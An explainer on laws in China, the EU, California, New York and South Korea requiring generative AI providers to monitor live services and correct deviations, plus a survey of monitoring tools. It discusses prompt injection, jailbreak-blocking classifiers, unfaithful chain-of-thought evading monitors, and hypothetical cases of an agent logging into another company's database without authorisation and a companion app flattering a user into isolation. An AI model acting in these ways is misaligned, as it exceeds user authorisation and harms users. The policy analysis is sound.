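# Duties of generative AI providers to monitor running services and correct deviations

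## Which laws impose the duty, and on whom

A generative AI service, such as a chatbot, image generator or AI companion, uses a trained model to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public. Since 2023, several governments have required the companies behind these services, after launch, to monitor them for abnormal behaviour, reassess risks, correct faults and report serious incidents to an authority. China states the duty most directly. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea impose parts of it in other ways and on quite different companies.

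### Developer, provider and customer

An AI companion app can involve three companies. The model developer trains the language model. The service provider rents access to that model through a programming interface (an API), gives it a name and a personality, and offers the app to the public. The business customer, or "deployer" in EU law, might be a chain of care homes that buys subscriptions for its residents. Large firms often hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT.

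The division matters because each company sees and controls something different. The app company can read the conversations and switch the app off, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The model developer can retrain it but knows little about the residents. The care homes know the residents but can do little to the software beyond cancelling the subscription. If the developer has released the model's parameters for download, it cannot see how the model behaves on another company's machines. Putting the whole duty on one company therefore risks giving it to one that can notice a fault but cannot fix it, or the reverse.

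Chinese law defines the provider broadly. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers any organisation or individual that offers a generative AI service, including through "programmable interfaces and other means". Both a model developer that sells API access and an app company that builds on it can fall under that definition. EU law separates the model from the finished system and defines a provider for each. California and New York laws bind only companies that train very large models.

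### Why a check before launch falls short

Much of product-safety law focuses on the period before sale. That works for a toaster, which stays the same after it is sold, but a generative AI service changes while people use it. Developers switch to new model versions, rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and add tools such as web search or memory. Any of these changes can invalidate a result from pre-launch testing.

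Users also find purposes that no tester had in mind, and some look for wordings that get past the safeguards. A test before launch can cover only the attacks that the testers knew about or invented.

An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents make the problem harder because the websites, files and other programs they work with change from day to day. An agent that behaved well in testing may encounter something on a live network that the tests did not include.

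Governments also require monitoring of the AI systems they buy. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires government agencies to test AI systems periodically after deployment and to monitor "AI drift", a gradual change in how a system performs, against measures they set in advance.

### China

The basic rules are the Interim Measures of 2023, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator, issued with six other departments. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services of any size offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a foreign AI service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it.

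Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by means such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. This duty begins when the provider discovers the content, and the Interim Measures do not expressly require continuous monitoring. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing (a registration with the regulator) for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

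A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies much of the missing detail. The standards authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), providers are to monitor inputs continuously for attacks, set up regular monitoring and evaluation of the model, deal promptly with safety problems that arise during service, and repeat their in-house safety assessment after important updates. They also need enough monitoring staff for the scale of the service. The standard measures outputs against a list of 31 risks.

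The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so a provider does not break the law merely by departing from it. But according to its introduction, the standard is meant to be used in filing and registration, testing and evaluation, so a company that needs to file has a strong reason to meet it. Its influence after filing is less clear. CSET doubts that the more stringent measures can be enforced, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. This doubt seems strongest for the measures that apply to a running service, because a provider wants less from the regulator a year after filing than it did when it filed. Large providers can hardly call the requirements impractical, since Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the drafting organisations. A small company that builds on another company's model is worse placed to comply,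 because the standard expects providers to fix problems through targeted fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Both change the model itself, so the small company may need the developer's help.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought the subject into a statute passed by the national legislature. Its new Article 20 commits the state to strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision for AI, but gives providers no specific new task. The law matters more to providers as a source of penalties, because the Interim Measures refer violations to it.

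The Interim Measures for human-like interaction services contain the most direct wording of the duty. The CAC and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style and that maintain emotional interaction with users in mainland China. They exclude customer-service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, teaching tools and research services, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

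Article 10 makes providers responsible for safety throughout the life of the service, from deployment through operation and upgrades to closure. Safety measures must go live together with the functions they protect. The central clause requires providers to "strengthen safety monitoring and risk assessment" and to "discover and correct system deviations without delay". Providers must also handle safety incidents and keep network logs as the law requires. The quotations are translated into English from *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa Partners.

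"Safety" translates the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety, the prevention of accidents and unforeseen faults, and security, the prevention of deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET uses "safety" in most of its translation of the national standard, while the standard's own English title uses "security". Under Article 10, the provider of a companion app therefore has to watch both for a character that starts encouraging self-harm unprompted and for an outsider who manipulates the character into doing so. The meaning of "system deviation" is less clear. City-Yuwa Partners use the Japanese term for a systematic error in the statistical sense, which would suggest a persistent bias more than a single bad answer. The measures contain no definition that settles which is meant.

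Article 10 has no size threshold, so the clause applies to a start-up with a few hundred users as much as to a market leader. Size does matter for the formal safety assessment, which a provider must carry out and submit to the provincial branch of the CAC. Providers must do this when, for example, a service launches, adds human-like functions, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

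The new measures add to the older rules without replacing any of them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The firm also thinks the measures are unlikely to reach offshore providers, because they have no clause on foreign services like the one in the 2023 rules. Its table of obligations covers the measures almost article by article and includes the logs from Article 10, but it leaves out the correction of deviations. The omission may reflect lawyers' focus on the concrete rules on minors and addiction.

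Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the scope of the measures. They argue that the core concepts need better definition and that the position of the regulated parties is unclear, and they propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. In the companion-app example, the app company would presumably have one set of duties and the developer of the underlying model another, which would help match each duty to the company able to perform it.

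### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Systemic risks include those that arise from the model's use, so the duty to assess and reduce them continues after release.

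These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The class covers AI for listed fields such as recruitment, education and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, but a recruitment tool that runs on the same model may well be.

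The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending act of 8 July known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the two articles probably have no practical effect until December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires.

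The Act also exempts operators of systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For a generative service with frequent model updates, the exemption could be short, depending on how authorities interpret "significant".

The amending act also covers cases where one company notices a fault but another can repair it. If a customer turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the customer legally becomes the provider, and the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many providers of general chatbots will surely add that sentence to their terms.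 These cooperation rules apply from the same postponed dates.

One new EU rule already applies to ordinary generative services. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". For the provider of an image generator, needing these safeguards amounts to a duty to monitor and correct. This duty applies regardless of size or computing power, but only to these two kinds of content. Deployers are treated much more lightly, and a business that uses a badly protected image generator for lawful work does not break the ban even if the provider does.

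### California and New York

The two American laws apply to companies that train the largest models, not to businesses that only build on those models. Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to the Californian text, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

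Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). This threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. The revenue threshold is the same in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

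The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. A model could therefore start below the computing threshold and cross it through updates after launch.

Neither state explicitly requires a developer to monitor a running service. New York's law requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the narrow class of events it has to report. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight, which a check before public release could miss. A developer that fails to follow its framework violates the law.

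So the developer largely writes its own monitoring duty, and it can limit its obligations and legal risk by promising little. Publishing the frameworks creates pressure to promise more, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare them. Smaller frontier developers need no framework, but they too must report critical safety incidents, which is hard to do without some monitoring.

The harms the frameworks address are also extreme. New York defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Harm to one vulnerable user of a companion app, which the Chinese measures mainly aim to prevent, falls far below that threshold.

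### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. By then, the EU's rules for the most capable models had applied for more than five months and California's for three weeks, although *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials presented the Act's safety obligations for frontier AI as a world first.

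The Act has separate rules for generative AI, "high-performance" AI and "high-impact" AI. The rules for generative AI require only transparency. The monitoring duty comes from Article 32, which covers high-performance AI. These are systems trained with a cumulative total of at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Their operators must manage risks across the life cycle and, according to the blog MARKKOREA (2026), monitor and respond to safety incidents. High-impact AI is used in sensitive fields such as public services and the assessment of school pupils. Its operators need a plan to protect users and a way for people to intervene. A system can be both high-performance and high-impact, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and then both sets of duties apply.

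It was at first hard to tell which companies in the supply chain each requirement covered. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, found little detail on this in the Act itself and looked to the later decree and the ministry's guidelines for answers. When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) presented the draft decree, it announced a grace period of at least one year for administrative fines.

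As of December 2026, the regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Who is bound | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers of generative AI services, including through an API | Service to the public in mainland China; assessment and filing if it can shape public opinion | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | The same providers, chiefly those that must file | Filing, testing and evaluation | Recommended standard, in effect since 1 November 2025 |
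| China: amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | The state | None for providers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| China: human-like interaction measures | Providers of services with continuing emotional interaction | Any size for Article 10; assessment at launch and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, among other occasions | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Applies since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
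| EU: AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Use in a listed field or as a safety component in a regulated product | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 (listed fields) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| EU: AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Providers of systems that can foreseeably produce the banned sexual content; deployers who use a system to make it | Purpose of the system, or lack of reasonable safeguards and correction | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
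| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | More than 10^26 training operations; "large" above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same two figures, plus a link to New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Operators of high-performance AI | At least 10^26 cumulative training operations | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |

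## What counts as a deviation

The Chinese measures on human-like interaction services do not define "system deviation", and translators disagree about the term. City-Yuwa Partners used the Japanese term for a systematic error, while Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), an English translation with commentary, uses "system bias". A provider that relied on the English version might look only for slanted or discriminatory answers.

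The rest of the text suggests that "deviation" has a broader meaning than statistical bias. Article 10 places the correction of deviations after monitoring and risk assessment and before the handling of safety incidents. A deviation therefore seems to be a problem that monitoring can detect and that the provider should fix before it does much harm. It can probably be quite minor, since Article 24 deals separately with major safety risks, for which the provider has to restrict functions or stop the service.

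Whether a system's behaviour counts as a deviation depends on the standard applied. Regulators in different regimes judge behaviour by a list of forbidden content, its effect on users, the provider's own risk limits, or the permission a user has given an agent. These standards overlap only in part, so a serious fault under one may not be a fault at all under another.

### Forbidden content

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has the most concrete yardstick. Its Appendix A, in the translation by CSET, lists 31 risks in five groups.

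| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
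| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health, defamation, using a person's likeness without permission, breach of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy; content without gross errors that still cannot help the user |

The two risks in the last group matter mainly for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information.

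To apply the list, an assessor takes a sample of outputs and checks each one for all 31 risks. The standard sets a minimum "qualified rate", which is the share of outputs with none of these risks. The check is fairly simple because the assessor doesn't need to know who received an output or what that person did next.

The list of 31 risks is open-ended because four of its five groups end with a catch-all entry, such as "other types of discriminatory content". The other 27 risks are specific.

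A model can also fail by refusing questions it should answer. Under the standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The test questions that a general model should not refuse include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore can't meet the standard by blocking every question that touches on politics.

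### The effect on users

The 2026 measures on human-like services also address how a service affects people over time. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes regulators as moving beyond algorithm performance and content compliance to the effects of AI on psychology, behaviour and social relationships.

An American case contributed to this change. The family of a teenager who killed himself sued the companion app Character.ai, alleging that one of its characters had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Chinese policy circles often cite the case, according to the Carnegie Endowment article *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). In September 2025 an influential Chinese standards body added addiction to human-like AI, and dependence on it, to its AI Safety Governance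 Framework 2.0.

Article 8 of the measures contains seven prohibitions. Several concern content, such as material that threatens national security or encourages suicide. One bars providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming their real relationships. Another bars emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and so harms their rights or interests.

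Flattery alone does not seem to be enough to break the rule. In City-Yuwa Partners' translation, the rule appears to require that excessive catering induce dependence and that the user's real relationships suffer. The provider can find flattery in its logs and guess at dependence from the hours a user spends on the app, but it will rarely learn whether the user's relationships have suffered. In practice, a provider that wants to comply has to treat flattery itself as a deviation, before it can show any harm.

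It is also debatable whether flattery is a "deviation" in the ordinary sense. Dong and Wang argue that it is a design choice, because companies sell emotional fit and tune their systems to favour replies that match the user's views, which keeps people on the app longer. They also cite experiments suggesting that flattering replies can make users less willing to repair their relationships. If Dong and Wang are right, a flattering companion is often working as its maker intended. Article 10 addresses intentional flattery by forbidding providers to make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Flattery that appears by accident, say after a model update, falls under the correction clause.

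A reply's effect also depends on the user. A reply that amuses one person may feed another's delusions. The measures give special protection to minors and older people, and Dong and Wang want to add people with mental illness or intellectual disabilities. That would extend protection to some of the people most at risk, but the provider would have to learn sensitive facts about users' health.

### The provider's own risk limits

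European and American rules for the largest models let companies set much of the standard they are judged by. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, each signatory whose models pose systemic risk writes a framework that divides risks into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The provider explains which safeguards each tier would require and why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

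Providers have some choice of subjects, but they must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other systemic risks.

A model crosses a tier when it becomes able to do something dangerous, even if it never does it. Tiers therefore differ from a list of bad outputs, and a model can give thousands of bad answers without coming near one. Capabilities are the only element providers must include in their tiers, though they may also include a model's tendencies.

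Another part of the Code comes closer to the everyday meaning of a deviation. The provider must send the AI Office a specification of how it intends the model to operate, covering the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (its standing instructions). The AI Office can compare a running model with that document. A mismatch counts if it undermines the provider's case that the risk is acceptable, but it does not automatically breach the Code.

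The safety frameworks under the Californian and New York laws work in a similar way. In California the developer sets the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Both laws leave most lesser misbehaviour to the developer's discretion.

### Permission to act

An agent can do something wrong without producing any objectionable text. On 8 May 2026 the CAC published a Q&A about a policy document on agents that it had issued with two other departments. In Sinocism's translation, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" as risks of agents with high autonomy and extensive permissions.

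According to Geopolitechs, the document distinguishes actions that must stay under direct human control, actions that a person may delegate, and actions that an agent may take by itself. According to the summary in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, agents must not exceed their authorisation, and users keep the final decision. An AI travel agent might compare flights by itself, buy a ticket within a budget the user has approved, and leave a loan application to the user. Buying a ticket above that budget would be a deviation even if the user liked the flight.

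A user's permission is not enough to rule out a deviation, because a user cannot authorise an agent to enter someone else's computer. The European Code lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that providers should consider as sources of systemic risk. A model is lawless in this sense if it acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in its position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. An agent that breaks into someone else's system is therefore lawless even if its user ordered it to.

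### Three events under the different rules

Suppose a chatbot writes an argument for the independence of a region of China. The standard lists incitement of separatism. If the content is illegal, the 2023 Interim Measures also require the provider to remove and correct it. Article 8 bars such content from companions as well. The European, American and South Korean rules do not treat the answer as a fault. A European provider might instead have to explain itself if its model suppressed such answers on a large scale, because the Code names freedom of expression among the interests to consider when looking for systemic risks.

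Suppose an AI companion becomes more flattering after an update. It praises every idea a lonely user has and tells her that her friends don't understand her, and she stops seeing them. This is close to a typical case under Article 8. An assessor applying the national standard would probably miss it. The standard lists danger to mental health, but an assessor who reads the messages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

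The European Code defines harmful manipulation as targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It lists public mental health among its examples of wider risks, so flattery by a model with hundreds of millions of users might qualify. The Code would not bind a small companion app that only rents the model. Article 5 of the AI Act does apply to small providers. It bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but accidental flattery is hard to classify as purposeful.

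*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) finds that California's and New York's separate laws on companion chatbots let users decide how close the relationship becomes and intervene only against extremes such as suicide and self-harm. China's draft measures instead start from the premise that users are vulnerable and require designers to build in social values. On Xin's account, the two American laws would do little about a chatbot that flatters its user unless the user showed signs of wanting to hurt herself.

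Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a supplier's prices. The agent finds a password on a public web page, logs in to the supplier's internal database and returns an accurate table. If the prices are trade secrets, the standard's list covers their disclosure. It does not cover the break-in, so an agent that searched the database and found nothing to report would still get a perfect score. The measures on human-like services do not apply to an ordinary work assistant. The policy document on agents fits the case well, since the user never authorised a login, but unlike the measures, it is guidance and not a regulation.

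Under the European Code, the break-in is evidence about lawlessness, loss of control and cyber risk, and the provider would have to take it into account. A single break-in with little damage need not change the provider's conclusion that the risk is acceptable. In California and New York, the break-in falls far short of a catastrophe, so it matters only if it suggests a catastrophic risk or if the developer promised more in its framework than the law requires. South Korea's general duty to monitor and respond to safety incidents might cover the break-in if the model is large enough. Ordinary laws against hacking may apply everywhere, but they don't generally require a provider to correct its model.

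| Rules | Separatist answer | Flattering companion | Agent in another company's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: 2023 Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes | Only if an output endangers health | No, though disclosing trade secrets is a listed risk |
| China: human-like interaction measures | Yes, for companions | Yes | No, for ordinary work assistants |
| China: 2026 policy document on agents | Only if an agent spreads harmful values | Partly, for agents used by minors and older people | Yes, as guidance |
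| EU: Article 55 and the Code | No | Only at very large scale | Yes, as evidence of systemic risk |
| EU: Article 5 | No | Only if purposefully manipulative and seriously harmful | No |
| California and New York: frontier laws | No | No | Only if linked to catastrophic risk or covered by the developer's framework |
| California and New York: companion laws | No | Mainly in cases of suicide or self-harm | No |
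| South Korea: Article 32 | No | Probably not | Possibly, for high-performance AI |

### Open or closed wording

The best argument for leaving "system deviation" undefined is that lists quickly go out of date. The list of 31 risks took effect in November 2025 without an entry for emotional dependence. Regulators covered that in April 2026 with rules that exclude ordinary work assistants, and in May they issued another document for agents. Under a broad reading of the term, a provider of AI companions has to correct a new kind of fault as soon as it appears, without waiting for the next set of rules. Signatories to the European Code are similarly expected to interpret its commitments according to their purpose, so that the text stays "future-proof".

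As a result, companies can't know when they comply. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that turning the December 2025 draft's provisions into concrete compliance measures would be "extremely difficult". The final version narrowed the scope to continuing emotional interaction, a term that Dong and Wang still find too abstract. They suggest looking at whether the exchanges continue over time, whether the system adapts to a particular user, whether its emotional replies go beyond the task, and whether the service has a purpose other than completing tasks. These criteria would help a company decide whether the measures apply to it, but would not tell it which behaviour it has to correct.

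A company in that position will probably correct whatever it thinks the regulator might dislike. In China that includes political speech, because the same list of risks covers both political control and user safety. The qualified rate gives a separatist slogan the same weight as advice that endangers a patient, so a provider can improve its score by correcting political answers without improving its health advice. The standard's guidance on keyword libraries makes this more likely, because it calls for at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the political group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for the other 14 risks, which include danger to health.

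Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Chinese regulators could keep the open clause and ask each provider to file a description of intended behaviour, like the one in the European Code, against which deviations could be judged. They could also require separate results for each group of risks, so that good scores on political risks could not hide bad scores on medical ones.

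## Monitoring inputs, outputs and users while the service runs

Nobody can read every conversation on a large service, so providers use software to pick out the few that a person should review. A typical system checks the user's message before the model replies, checks the reply, records the exchange and sends suspicious cases to a human reviewer, who can escalate them. None of the laws prescribes this whole sequence, though the Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 comes closest. California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots focus on users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and the European Code of Practice deals mostly with patterns across many users.

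Suppose a user of a companion app writes, "I can't do this any more." She may mean her job, a video game or her life. The app has a second or two to determine how to handle the message.

### Checking the message

Section 5.3 of the Chinese standard, on continuous monitoring of inputs, lists three kinds of attack in CSET's translation. In an injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will process, so that it follows them instead of the user's. Data theft means extracting information that the service should not reveal. Adversarial attacks use inputs crafted to make the model malfunction. An agent's inputs include every web page and file it opens, so a provider that screens only what the user types will miss many injection attacks.

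Section 6.5 of the standard requires the provider to detect illegal or "unhealthy" user input with keywords, classification models or other means. The provider must also set and announce a rule for taking measures, such as suspending the service, when a user enters such material many times in a row or a certain number of times in one day. The standard leaves the number to the provider.

This rule works badly for users in distress. Under the standard, unhealthy information includes content that endangers physical or mental health. If the woman goes on to write about hurting herself, a crude filter could count each message towards a suspension and cut her off just when the rules on companions require the provider to help. A companion app needs to distinguish people in danger from people who misuse the service before it applies any automatic penalty.

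### Keyword filters, classifiers and probes

A keyword filter compares a text with a list of words and phrases. The standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates at least once a week. The minimum numbers for the political and discrimination risks add up to only 2,500, so the provider can choose what the other 7,500 cover. A provider of AI companions would benefit from using many of them for health and fraud.

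Keyword filters are fast, cost almost nothing to run, and always make clear why a message was flagged. But they ignore context. A list that contains "suicide" blocks a pupil's question about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* but misses "I can't do this any more". Adding that phrase to the list would also flag pupils who are complaining about homework. Users also invent new spellings and code words, which is presumably why the standard calls for weekly updates.

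A classifier is a machine-learning model that developers train on labelled examples to sort texts into categories. It gives each new text a score for each category and flags the text if a score exceeds a threshold set by the provider. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. According to the standard's reference methods, classifiers should cover all 31 listed risks. Unlike a keyword filter, a classifier can take the earlier conversation into account, so the same sentence can score low after a complaint about a spreadsheet and high after weeks of talk about a death in the family.

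In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested one classifier that screens a Claude model's inputs and another that screens its outputs, to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Across 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

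A third kind of monitor, often called a probe, uses the model's internal activity. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here the *h* values are the activations, and developers learn the weights *w* and the constant *b* from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The probe also uses the model's own processing of the text, which may distinguish two readings of a sentence better than the words alone.

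*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines probes with ordinary classifiers. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computing. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing required to run a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

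Those results are impressive, but they come from a subject where experts can usually agree on whether a text helps someone build a chemical weapon. They will agree much less often on whether an AI companion has encouraged emotional dependence, and a classifier trained on inconsistent labels will be inconsistent too. A provider of companions therefore shouldn't expect an error rate near 0.05% when detecting such encouragement.

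Probes also require access to the model's internal activations. The model developer has this access, and so does a company that hosts a downloaded model itself. An app company that uses a model through an API normally receives only text, so it has to rely on keywords and text classifiers.

Developers of reasoning models can also monitor the chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Many providers hide this text from users, and the European Commission's Code mentions monitoring it as one possible method, since outsiders can't. This monitoring is especially useful for agents, because their plans may appear in the text before they act. But the Code also refers to "unfaithful" traces, which do not match how the model reached its answer, and to chains of thought becoming harder for people to read. A chain of thought that shows no problems is therefore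 weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Checking the reply

Replies need checking as well as inputs, because a model can produce a harmful reply to a harmless message. This check can run once the reply is complete or while the model is still writing it. Stopping a reply partway limits the harm but leaves the user with an unfinished sentence, which could itself be upsetting in a conversation about self-harm. A provider can avoid this by briefly holding the reply back and replacing it if necessary.

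Article 9 of the Chinese measures on human-like services requires technical measures and staff for content management that suit the service's type, size and users. The measures do not name output filters, but Latham & Watkins conclude that Article 9 makes content moderation essential, and they give output filtering as one way to avoid the content that Article 8 prohibits. In the EU, the Code lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation. A signatory can choose other measures, but any it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

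A filter that checks one reply at a time will miss the flattering companion from the earlier example. The provider has to track the relationship over weeks, including how long the user stays, how often she returns at night and whether the companion ever disagrees with her. Article 18 of the measures makes some of this monitoring necessary, because a provider that finds a user tending towards excessive dependence or addiction must remind her, by a pop-up or similar means, that an AI is producing the replies.

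The same article requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins list this among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa Partners' translation, it applies to all users. This seems the better reading because the reminder has its own sentence and its own condition. Under the narrower reading, a provider would time only the users it already suspected of dependence.

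American rules also require providers to keep track of time. California's companion law requires a reminder at least every three hours for users whom the operator knows to be minors. New York requires one every three hours for all users, according to Xin. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed further bills to protect children online (CBS News, *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*, 2026). They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). A session limit is easy to program, but to apply it only to children, a provider has to know which users are children.

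### Keeping a record

Article 10 of the Chinese measures sets no retention period for the network logs it requires, but the Cybersecurity Law sets a general minimum of six months. These logs record events and connections and need not contain the full text of conversations. A provider that kept only the legal minimum might be able to show that the woman used the app at 11 p.m. but not what the companion told her.

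Under the standard's assessment methods, a provider should also have monitoring logs or records, and separate records of how it handled the problems it found, which matter when inspectors review them. Keeping logs would not be enough without evidence that the provider used what monitoring showed to improve its content.

Some models run on phones, toys or cars instead of the provider's servers. For these, section 6.7 requires a security module on the device. The module must review generated content with keyword libraries or similar technology and keep safety logs that can either be uploaded when the device is online or exported locally. The provider must also update the keywords regularly when the device is connected, send patches for security flaws, and repeatedly remind users who have gone a long time without a major model update. Users must activate the service through an official channel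 before using it, so the provider has contact with the device at least once.

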